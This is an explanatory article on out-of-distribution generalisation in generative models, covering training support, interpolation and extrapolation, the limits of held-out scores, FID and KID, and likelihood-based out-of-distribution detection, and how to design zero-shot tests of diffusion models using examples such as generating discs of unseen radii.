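# Out-of-distribution generalisation in generative models: producing correct outputs beyond the training support

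## What is generation outside the training support?

A generative model, or generator, learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs, videos, molecules or sentences, and then produces new samples from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on one widely used family of generators, uses p_data for the unknown distribution behind the examples and p_φ for the distribution defined by a network with adjustable parameters φ. Training adjusts φ to bring p_φ as close to p_data as a finite set of examples allows. Generation means drawing samples from p_φ.

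Many generators also take a condition, an input that specifies what to generate, such as a label, a number, a line of text, or the first frames of a video. Such a generator learns a distribution over outputs x for each condition c, written p(x | c).

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. Informally, it is where examples can fall. The support of a die roll is the set of whole numbers from 1 to 6, so 3.5 and 7 lie outside it. Generation outside the training support means producing correct outputs for targets that the training distribution gives no probability.

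"Out of distribution" is a broader term than "outside the training support". *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) explains it with a translation system. If the system learns from United Nations documents and then translates other United Nations documents, the new material is in-distribution because the same process produced both. Requests from the public, with different word frequencies and looser sentences, are out of distribution. Yet many of those sentences could have appeared in a United Nations document, only less often, so a shift in frequencies can leave the support unchanged. Arjovsky also points out that out-of-distribution generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions, because training data provide no information about unrelated test data. This applies fully when the target lies outside the support.

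### How a diffusion model works

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from diffusion models, which generate a sample by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The standard training method goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Each training step takes a real image, picks a noise level at random, and adds that much random noise to every pixel. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the condition, if there is one, and predicts the added noise. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction across many images and noise levels. Predicting the noise is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. Song and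 Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained their network on the score directly.

Sampling works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes a little of it. The result goes back into the network at a slightly lower noise level, often for hundreds of steps. The standard sampler also adds some fresh noise at every step but the last, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes. Other samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the final image. The network receives the condition at every step, so a request for "a large red disc" influences the image throughout sampling.

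### Three meanings of "novel"

A simple example helps distinguish the terms. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on 64×64-pixel images of a disc. They conditioned the models on the disc's radius, given as a number, and trained them on the 16 whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Suppose for now that the disc can also be anywhere on the canvas.

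A picture can be novel because it is not in the training sample. For example, a generator that draws a disc of radius 12 where no training picture had one has done more than copy. But the picture is still within the training support, because the training distribution could have produced it.

A picture can also lie outside the support of the outputs, meaning that sampling from the training distribution would never produce it. A square and a disc of radius 25 are both examples. Lying outside the support does not in itself make a picture good. If a generator responds to a request for radius 12 with a smudge, the smudge is also outside the support, but it is a mistake.

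The request itself can also be new, meaning that it lies outside the support of the conditions. For example, no training picture was paired with the number 25. The right answer to an unseen request is usually an unseen output, but it can be a familiar one. If the pictures show arrows and the training angles run from 0 to 359 degrees, then a request for 450 degrees is new, but the right answer is the familiar arrow at 90 degrees.

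The difference between outputs and conditions matters because the training loss only covers conditions that appear in the data. For a conditional generator, the loss is essentially an average over those conditions of the mismatch between p_data(x | c) and p_φ(x | c). The usual measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where the data have some. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that this forces the model to cover the data's support. Any probability the model places outside that support reduces what is left for the data, so a perfect fit to p(x | 12) contains only discs of radius 12. The average has no term for the request "25", so two generators with exactly the same training loss can produce quite different pictures for it. Which picture a generator produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever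 in the architecture, the encoding of the condition or the training leads it to one fit to the data over another.

### Interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

Radius is a factor of variation, a quantity that describes an example. Requests outside the support of the conditions can be classified by how their factor values relate to those in training.

A request for radius 12.5 is interpolation because the value is unseen but inside the training range. It is still strictly outside the support, since the training radii are 16 separate numbers with gaps between them. Papers often use "support" loosely to mean the whole range from 5 to 20, which causes few problems when the gaps are small. A request for radius 3 or 25 is extrapolation because the value is outside the training range.

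Now suppose the discs have colours, and every red disc in the training set has a radius from 5 to 12 and every blue disc a radius from 13 to 20. A red disc of radius 18 is then an unseen combination, because the training set includes red discs and discs of radius 18 but no disc that is both. Generating unseen combinations correctly is called "compositional" or "combinatorial" generalisation. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that the training set includes. Here it includes 16 of the 32 pairs of colour and radius, so coverage is one half.

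The nearest-support baseline is a simple rule to compare with extrapolation. It answers an unseen request with the closest training value. If the largest disc in training has radius 20, the baseline draws a disc of radius 20 when asked for 25. A generator that does the same has not extended the relation between the requested number and the disc's size, even if its image looks clean.

### Why pixel space is the wrong place to draw the line

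The convex hull is the common way to generalise the range of a single factor to data with many dimensions. It contains every weighted average of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest point to the largest, so the hull of the 16 training radii is the interval from 5 to 20. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

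Problems arise when the points are images, which have one coordinate for every pixel. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new data point almost never falls inside the convex hull of any training set of realistic size. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 that threshold is about eleven trillion examples, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

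The geometric reason is that in high dimensions nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which uses the same definition of extrapolation, illustrates this in two dimensions. If points are scattered on a circle, each one lies outside the convex hull of the others, even though they all come from the same distribution.

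Real images do not fill pixel space. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) observe that drawing pixel values uniformly at random would, in practice, never produce a natural image, and that a natural image can be described with far fewer numbers than it has pixels. They call this smaller number the intrinsic dimension and say it can be thought of as the number of factors of variation. But new points can still fall outside the convex hull of the training data when the intrinsic dimension is low. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a curve, so that a single number fixed each point, and let the curve bend through more and more dimensions. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains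 the data, which increases as the curve bends through more dimensions. When Gaussian data stayed within a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not increase the number of examples needed.

Replacing pixels with the internal features of a trained network does not help much either. Balestriero and colleagues took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and picked some of its 512 features at random. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images. This dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Since networks still do well on such test images, they concluded that lying inside or outside the hull indicates very little about whether a model will generalise.

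The disc example shows that the hull is a poor test of extrapolation in pixel space. If every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), each picture is a corner of a cube with 4,096 dimensions, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. Any disc picture that is not an exact copy of a training picture therefore lies outside the training hull. A familiar disc moved slightly to the left counts as extrapolation, and so does a disc of radius 25. But the average of a small disc and a large one, which has a white core and a grey ring, lies in the hull even though it is not a disc of any radius.

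The same pictures are easy to sort in the space of factors, where radius takes one dimension and position takes two more. A radius of 12.5 lies between training values, while a radius of 25 does not. This is why controlled studies use the space of factors to decide what counts as outside the training support. Sethi and colleagues describe extrapolation in their tests as a shift in the space of conditions, and the experimenter sets those conditions exactly.

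Describing images by their factors has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the factors, and nobody has a full list for ordinary photographs, which is one reason so many of the tests use synthetic pictures. The description also affects what counts as distant. If the training angles run from 45 to 315 degrees, a request for 0 degrees looks far outside the interval, but it is only 45 degrees around the circle from the nearest training angle. A hull around factors can also mislead. If red is coded as 0 and blue as 1, the red disc of radius 18 lies outside the hull of the training pairs, just as a disc of radius 25 does, even though red and radius 18 each occurred in training. This is a good reason to give unseen combinations their own name. A hull is still a workable boundary for a handful of numerical factors, and experiments on videos of colliding balls use one, but the earlier problem would return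 with hundreds of factors.

### Zero density and very low density

Two distributions can have different supports even when no realistic training set would distinguish them. Suppose the designer of the disc set had drawn the radii from a bell curve with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, cut off at zero, instead of listing 16 values. The density at radius 25 would then be positive, so 25 would belong to the support. But a radius of 25 or more would turn up only about once in 25 billion draws. A training set of a million pictures would almost certainly contain none, and a generator trained on it would learn no more about large discs than one trained on a distribution that excludes them.

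Song and Ermon pointed out that a region with almost no probability usually contributes no training examples, so there is no data from which to estimate the score there. They illustrated this with a mixture of two well-separated Gaussian clusters in the plane. Although both clusters have positive density everywhere, the network's estimate of the score was reliable only near their centres.

Models, too, rarely give an output a probability or density of exactly zero. Gaussian noise has the whole space as its support, so adding any amount of it to a distribution over images gives every possible image a positive density. Song and Ermon did this with noise of variance 0.0001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is hardly visible. In language models, the last step, the softmax, turns each candidate word's score into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the total. An exponential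 is never zero, so every word has some probability at every position, and so does every finite text. Read literally, "outside the support" would therefore describe nothing that such a model could produce.

Practical tests therefore focus on regions of very low density, where training examples are absent or too rare for the model to have learned from them. In a synthetic test, the experimenter can still make a condition's probability exactly zero by leaving it out of the training data. For language models trained on huge collections of text, theorists instead use the set of likely outputs.

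### What a generator can output and what it does output

If a generator gives every output some probability, showing that it can produce an unusual one proves little. This question first came up with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network turns a vector of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image, while a second network is trained to distinguish such images from real ones. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) used an early convolutional GAN called DCGAN, with training sets that included CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They chose 128 target images from other collections, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters, and searched for latent vectors that would make the trained generator reproduce them. The search adjusted the vector step by step to reduce the pixel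 difference from the target, with a penalty that kept the vector's mean, variance and higher moments close to those of a random draw.

The search worked for generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. With CIFAR-10, the average squared error per pixel fell from about 0.011 for latent vectors of length 100 to about 0.004 for length 512. Nearly all the vectors also passed a statistical test meant to catch inputs that do not look random. The search failed for a generator trained on coloured digits, a much less varied set, and for a different GAN architecture, even with CIFAR-10.

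Passing the test does not make those outputs likely, because the test only checks whether the numbers in the vector, taken together, look like random draws. A shuffled pack of cards also looks random, but its exact order will almost certainly never be dealt again. The model could generate the faces and shoes, but only a search guided by the target image would find them.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, found the same split in diffusion models. They froze a model trained only on dog faces and ran a deterministic sampler backwards, from an image to the noise that would produce it. Running the sampler forwards again rebuilt images of human faces, churches and galaxies as well as dogs. But when they drew the starting noise at random in the usual way, they got dogs. The noise patterns for other subjects lay in separate regions,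 and a linear classifier distinguished them from the dog patterns with 97% to 100% accuracy.

To generate new faces or galaxies from the frozen model, Zhu and colleagues needed 1,000 images of the new subject to guide their search, and they discarded about 84% of the candidate starting points. Some of the remaining points could still lead back to images of dogs. The method extends what the model can do, but the example images supplied the information that the model lacked. It is therefore not zero-shot transfer, which means using a model on a new target without further training or examples from that target.

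A later theorem suggests that reachability depends little on training. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for several common building blocks of neural networks, almost every setting of the parameters gives a function that can produce any output from some input. The result extends to diffusion models with deterministic samplers. It guarantees that the input exists but gives no practical way to find it. Where the theorem applies, a disc generator trained only on radii up to 20 has some starting noise that produces a perfect disc of radius 25. But a user who types "25" gets an output from ordinary random noise, and what that noise produces has to be measured.

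## Why does a held-out test not certify extrapolation?

Researchers usually evaluate a generator with a held-out test. They set aside some examples from the training distribution, train the model on the rest, and score it on the examples it has not seen. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) explains that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

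### Two generators with the same score

Write p(c) for the probability of condition c in training, and ℓ(c) for a generator's expected loss on that condition, from 0 for a correct output to 1 for a completely wrong one. The held-out score estimates the average loss

L_P = Σ p(c) ℓ(c),

where the sum runs over all conditions. With enough independent test examples the estimate is good. For 10,000 of them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error above 0.02 at less than one in a thousand.

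As with the training loss, a condition outside the support adds nothing to this sum, so two generators that behave identically within the support have the same L_P, however much they differ outside it. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of L_P.

In the disc example, the training radii run from 5 to 20 pixels and every disc is centred on the canvas. An "exact" generator draws a disc of the requested radius r. A "capped" generator draws a disc of radius min(r, 20), which matches the nearest-support baseline for requests above 20. The two tie on every held-out set with radii between 5 and 20, even for unseen values such as 12.5. At r = 30, the exact generator is still correct, but the capped one draws a disc of radius 20. That disc's overlap with the correct one, commonly measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is (20/30)², or about 0.44.

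A test just outside the range might not distinguish the two generators either. At r = 21 the overlap is (20/21)², or 0.91, which is above the 0.90 that Sethi and colleagues require to count a disc as correct. At r = 25 the overlap falls to 0.64.

Developers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. Because the exact generator and the capped one tie on that loss, this rule does not favour the exact one.

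### Regions too rare for the test

A weaker form of the same problem arises when a region of conditions has a small but nonzero training probability. If that probability is 0.00001, the chance that 10,000 random test examples all miss the region is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. The test would need about 300,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the region.

One test example from the region would hardly change the score. A generator that fails on every request in the region and succeeds everywhere else has a true accuracy of 99.999%. An experimenter who suspects a weakness there has to sample the region deliberately and report the generator's score on it separately.

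### What the density ratio guarantees

A held-out score does carry over to a different distribution of requests if the two distributions are close enough in a particular sense. Let q(c) be the probability of condition c in the target distribution, and suppose that the correct outputs for each condition stay the same. The target loss is

L_Q = Σ q(c) ℓ(c) = Σ [q(c)/p(c)] p(c) ℓ(c) ≤ M · L_P,

where M is the largest value of the density ratio q(c)/p(c). The middle step multiplies and divides by p(c). The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can only increase the sum because losses are never negative.

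For example, suppose the 16 training radii are equally likely and users ask only for the four largest, each equally often. Each of those four has probability 1/16 in training and 1/4 in use, so M is 4. If a generator's loss is 0.01 on the training distribution, its loss on the target distribution is at most 0.04.

The guarantee weakens quickly for regions that are rare in training. If half of users' requests fall in the region with training probability 0.00001, and the mix of requests within it stays the same, the ratio of target to training probability there is 50,000. A generator that fails on every request in that region and on no others has a training-distribution loss of 0.00001 and a target loss of 0.5, the most the bound allows.

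At r = 30 the training probability is zero, so the ratio is infinite. The derivation then divides by zero and no longer bounds the target loss. The capped generator has a loss of exactly 0 on the training distribution, but its loss at r = 30 is 0.56 if we measure loss as one minus the overlap.

When the ratio is infinite, there is no guarantee, but the generator may still work. If every requested radius grew by a thousandth of a pixel, the old and new requests would have no value in common and the ratio would be infinite, yet any sensible generator would still work. Arjovsky notes that f-divergences, a family of distances built from density ratios that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be arbitrarily large for distributions that are close together but have disjoint supports. To use that closeness, we have to assume that the generator's error changes slowly with the condition,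 and a held-out test cannot check that assumption beyond the training range.

A classical bound on accuracy, described by Miller and colleagues, also fails to certify extrapolation. It guarantees that a model's accuracy on two distributions differs by no more than the distance between them. One such distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This distance equals 1 when the supports are disjoint, so the bound allows a model with perfect held-out accuracy to have any accuracy from 0 to 100% on the target distribution.

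Held-out scores can be more useful than the bound suggests when the ratios stay moderate. Arjovsky reports a theorem that compares classifiers by their worst performance on any distribution within a fixed f-divergence of the training distribution. One classifier does better than another by this measure exactly when it does better on the training distribution. This justifies ranking classifiers by their held-out error, but only for shifts that change how often familiar cases occur.

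### FID and KID need the missing images

Image generators have no single correct output for a request such as "a dog", so researchers often compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into a list of 2,048 features. The method then summarises each set of pictures by the mean μ of its features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

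FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures the gap between the average features and the second the mismatch in their spread. This is a squared distance between two Gaussian distributions, so FID can miss differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares pictures in pairs, without the Gaussian summary. The similarity of two pictures is k(u, v) = (u·v/d + 1)³, where u and v are their lists of features and d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity between two real pictures, plus the average between two generated ones, minus twice the average between a real and a generated one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero.

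Both formulas require real pictures of the target. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, call this a circularity. People want a generator for unseen conditions because they have no real samples of them, but the standard measures of its output require those samples.

Using the training pictures as the reference instead can give the wrong generator the better score. When someone requests radius 30, the capped generator returns a disc of radius 20, which looks just like a training picture. The exact generator returns a disc larger than any in the training set, so its distance to the training pictures will tend to be greater. If the experimenter pools all conditions, a generator that ignores the requested radius and draws a random training disc would get a nearly perfect FID.

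An experimenter can test extrapolation by withholding conditions for which real samples exist. Demirel and colleagues did this with RxRx1, a collection of microscope images covering 4 cell types and 1,138 treatments with siRNA (short pieces of RNA that reduce the activity of chosen genes), or 4,552 combinations. They tested on 25 combinations absent from training and used the real images of those combinations to compute KID. This gives direct evidence about those 25, but KID cannot be computed for a combination that no laboratory has photographed, because there are no real images to compare against.

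### The data do not determine the answer

Proposition 1 of Demirel and colleagues implies that no score computed only from the observed real data can certify that a generator is fully faithful to a target missing from that data. Let a be a list of attributes, such as cell type and treatment, let y be the features of an image, and let S be the set of attribute combinations in the data. If a combination a* is not in S, the distribution of y at a* is not identifiable from the observed data without assumptions that relate observed and unobserved combinations. "Identifiable" means that the observed distribution and the stated assumptions leave only one possibility.

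The proposition is informal, but a short example explains the reasoning. Suppose a laboratory has photographed treated cells of types A and B, and untreated cells of types A, B and C, but has never tried the treatment on type C. In one world, the treatment shrinks the nuclei of C cells, as it does with A and B. In another, C cells lack the gene that the treatment acts on, so it has no effect. Both worlds produce the same distribution of observed images. If a model generates an image of a treated C cell with a shrunken nucleus, any score based on the observed data and this image has the same value in both worlds, but the image is correct in only one. More photographs of the observed combinations would not help determine whether it is correct.

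The proposition concerns attributes with finite lists of values, but the same construction works for a radius of 30. The exact and capped rules describe two worlds that agree on all the training discs. People find the exact rule obvious because they already know what a radius is.

Assumptions can justify extrapolation, but a plausible assumption may still be too weak to determine the answer from the available data. Demirel and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no attributes in which the data contain only 0000 (all absent) and 1111 (all present). Suppose each attribute adds a fixed amount to some measured feature, regardless of the others. The data determine the total difference D between the two combinations, but not how much each attribute contributes. The unseen combination 1000 would differ from 0000 by D if the first attribute accounts for the whole difference, but by D/4 if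 all four contribute equally.

Adding the four combinations with a single attribute present would settle this. The data would then have what Demirel and colleagues call reference coverage, meaning that they include one reference combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. Reference coverage requires 5 of the 16 combinations for four yes-or-no attributes, and would require 1,141 of the 4,552 for RxRx1. It allows comparison of attribute values one at a time, which is the basis of Demirel and colleagues' proposed trust score for individual images. It does not determine how attributes interact, so the full distribution at an unseen combination remains unidentified.

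### Likelihoods outside the support

Some generators can compute a likelihood, the density that the model assigns to a picture. If low likelihood reliably marked pictures from outside the training distribution, it could at least warn that a generator was extrapolating. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, whose invertible steps let it compute densities exactly, on the pictures of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to the photographs of house numbers in SVHN.

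The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to unseen CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464. Bits per dimension is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generator had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

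*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. One is that the points of highest density can be unlike typical samples. If a distribution consists of 1,000 independent standard normal variables, its density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every draw lands about 32 units from that point. A foreign image can fall in such a region of high density and low total probability. Other explanations are that the model estimates the density inaccurately, or that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features common to many image collections and only a little on what the picture shows.

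Proposed remedies include comparing the likelihoods of two models, correcting for image complexity, and testing whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists these and others but still calls the effect a paradox that motivates new methods.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the difficulty would remain even with accurate density estimates. Deciding whether a picture x comes from a foreign distribution depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. They illustrate this with training data from a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign data from one centred at 2. The best density model is centred at 0, but it gives a training point at −2 the same density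 as a foreign point at 2. Moving the model's centre far to the left improves detection because the density then falls steadily towards the foreign data, but the resulting model describes the training data very poorly.

Their experiments with real images gave similar results. Larger versions of a generator called RealNVP fitted photographs of faces better but did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 images better. The loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern diffusion model, also failed to separate foreign images from familiar ones. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partially trained models detected foreign images better than fully trained ones in most cases. A better fit to the training distribution therefore does not guarantee better detection.

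Even a perfect detector would not show whether the generator extrapolates correctly. A correct disc of radius 30 and a smudge both lie outside the support, so the true training density cannot rank them. The generator's likelihood for its own output given the request "30" does not help either, because the capped generator gives its highest likelihood to a disc of radius 20.

### Accuracy that rises together

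The arguments so far show what could happen. In practice, there is strong evidence that image classifiers that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. They stretched both axes near 0 and 100% to make small differences there visible.

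When each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original test, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection made in a similar way, and for 98.4% when the new data were satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved it along the same line. Accuracy was often considerably lower on the new data, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

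The pattern did not hold for other shifts. In Camelyon17, models judge whether a patch of a tissue image contains a tumour, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from training. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. The choice of test data can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found coherent groups of images within popular shifted test sets for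 which the positive trend did not hold, which pooling them with the other images had concealed. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) attributes the trend to benchmarks that leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

Another difficulty is that, with a very large training set, a supposedly unfamiliar test may resemble something the model has already seen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about models trained on images from across the web.

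The classifier results also concern an easier kind of generalisation, because the correct output for a new photograph of a cat is still "cat", a label that appears in the training data. To generate a disc of radius 30, a model has to produce an output unlike any in its training data. Evidence from generators is therefore more relevant, but there is less of it.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on other collections and tasks. It found that the training data determined this relationship, while model size and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. This partly supports the objection, since a lower loss on one collection can predict a lower loss on another when the training data stay the same. But the prediction changes with the training data, and the comparison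 does not show that any of the test text lay outside the training support.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) provides a partial test with image diffusion models. It uses a generator as a classifier by choosing the label under which the generator best accounts for an image. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. As the diffusion model's held-out loss fell during training, its accuracy rose, with blond and non-blond people weighted equally, and blond men became more likely under the model. The generator was learning to separate hair colour from gender, but the test is only partial because CelebA does contain some blond men.

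Controlled tests with values truly absent from the training data give the objection less support. Sethi and colleagues trained the same rotation model ten times from different random starting points. All ten runs scored 100% on the training angles but differed widely on angles outside that range, so the in-distribution scores could not be used to predict which runs would extrapolate.

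## How are zero-shot tests designed and read?

A held-out score doesn't show how a generator behaves beyond its training support, so experimenters have to test this directly. In a zero-shot test, they ask the generator for targets absent from its training data, give it no examples of them, and measure whether the outputs are correct.

"Zero-shot" also has a looser meaning. When researchers report the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches photographs with captions, they usually mean that nobody trained it on the benchmark's labelled examples. The animals and objects in the benchmark may still be common in CLIP's training data. Such a score can be useful, but it does not test generation or recognition outside the training support.

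### Building the test

The experimenter starts by choosing a factor and varying it while everything else stays fixed or varies at random. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) does this in MOSAIC, a collection of computer-rendered scenes whose counting images contain one to ten spheres. If scenes with more spheres had always contained smaller ones, a request for ten would have tested size as well as number.

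The next step is to list the exact values in the training range, including any that data augmentation adds. Sethi and colleagues randomly mirrored their training images of discs, which is harmless because a mirrored disc keeps its radius. Mirroring their arrows could have invalidated the rotation test. If angles are measured from the horizontal, a left-right flip turns an arrow at 180 degrees into one at 0 degrees, the angle farthest from the training range.

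The target must then stay out of every stage of training, including the training of any pretrained parts. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) documented an early failure to do this in image classification. A standard test used photographs of 50 kinds of animals and reserved 10 for testing. But the image features came from a network trained on ImageNet, whose labelled classes included six of the ten: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. With a new split that avoided ImageNet's classes, the best method's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 59.9%. Some of the drop could reflect harder animals in the new split. However, every method had scored higher on the overlapping classes than on the others, and results changed little for collections of birds and scenes, where few test classes overlapped.

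Generators have similar weak points. Many take their conditions from a pretrained text encoder, whose training data may have included the target. Many also work on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a separately trained decoder turns the code into a picture. Jeong and colleagues used a pretrained compressor but trained the network that processes the condition from scratch, so the compressor could contribute information about how pictures look but not about which picture belongs to the label "seven". Sethi and colleagues avoided the issue by working directly with pixels in their main experiments.

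The experimenter's choices can also leak information about the target. If someone tries several designs and keeps the one that extrapolates best, its score on the same test tends to be too favourable. Sethi and colleagues cite extrapolation results as one reason for their default way of feeding conditions into the model, so the default's scores may be slightly too favourable.

The experimenter chooses the unseen targets. For interpolation, these can be midpoints between training values, and for extrapolation, a fixed set of values on either side of the training range. Unseen combinations need more care. In a grid of ten colours by ten counts, removing cells at random can delete an entire row, so that a test of an unseen pairing becomes a test of an unseen colour. Sethi and colleagues therefore drew combinations for training at random and added one for every value still missing. In a small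 grid, these additions raise coverage noticeably, from a nominal 25% to 50% with four shapes and three counts.

Jeong and colleagues removed whole diagonals of the grid instead. A diagonal contains one cell from each row and one from each column, so removing five of the ten diagonals leaves every colour with five counts and every count with five colours. They added images to the remaining cells to keep the training set about the same size. Otherwise, a model trained on fewer combinations would also have had fewer images, and either difference could have explained a lower score.

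The test should measure the named factor directly. For a disc's radius, a program can separate the disc from the background, count its pixels A, and calculate r = √(A/π). When no simple formula exists, researchers often train a classifier to measure the factor, as Jeong and colleagues did. However, a classifier with ten classes must assign every picture to one of them, even a broken picture. One remedy is to let the tool reject pictures, as in the shape test of Sethi and colleagues, which fails any object that fits none of its templates well.

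The whole procedure, including training, needs to be repeated with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Generating more pictures from one trained model is not a substitute, because they all depend on the same learned parameters. In the counting test of Sethi and colleagues, three runs averaged 52.5% on unseen counts, with a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points. The standard error of that average is about 20 points, so it is only a rough estimate of the typical result.

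Accuracy should be plotted against distance from the support, because a single average depends on how far the test reaches. Suppose a disc generator is right up to radius 24 and wrong from 25 onwards. It scores 40% on radii 21 to 30, but only 20% on radii 21 to 40 on a larger canvas. Comparing factors such as size and rotation also requires a common unit, such as a fraction of the training range's width. Radius 30 lies 10 pixels beyond a training range 15 pixels wide, or two thirds of its width. An arrow at 0 degrees lies 45 degrees beyond a range of 270 degrees, or one sixth. A higher score for rotation could therefore mean only that its test stayed closer to the training range.

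### Two yardsticks

A score of 10% or an error of half a degree is hard to interpret without a baseline. The nearest-support baseline shows how well a generator could do by copying the closest training value. Sethi and colleagues calculated that, in their tests, copying passes at only one of the 14 radii outside the training range, radius 21, for a score of 7.1%. It passes at ten of the 89 angles, those within 5 degrees of the training range, for a score of 11.2%. It scores zero on unseen positions and counts.

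Inside the range, the baseline scores about 70% on the unseen radii between training values. It scores 100% on the unseen angles, because each is half a degree from a training angle and the test tolerates an error of 5 degrees. A generator's perfect score on the angle test is therefore no evidence that it does more than copy. Evidence of that would have to come from the average error or a stricter tolerance.

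The other yardstick is the measuring tool's own error on correct examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, generated videos of moving balls and calculated each ball's speed from its position in successive frames. They applied the same procedure to videos from their simulator, where they knew the true speeds, and found an average error of 0.010 for a ball moving steadily. A generator with an error of 0.012 on familiar conditions was therefore close to the limit of what the tool could detect.

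A small technical choice can limit how low the measured error can go. Sethi and colleagues measured angles by comparing each arrow with templates drawn at whole degrees. In the interpolation test, the requested angles fall halfway between whole degrees, so even a perfect arrow gets an error of 0.5 degrees. The models' average error of 0.54 degrees was almost as low as the method allowed.

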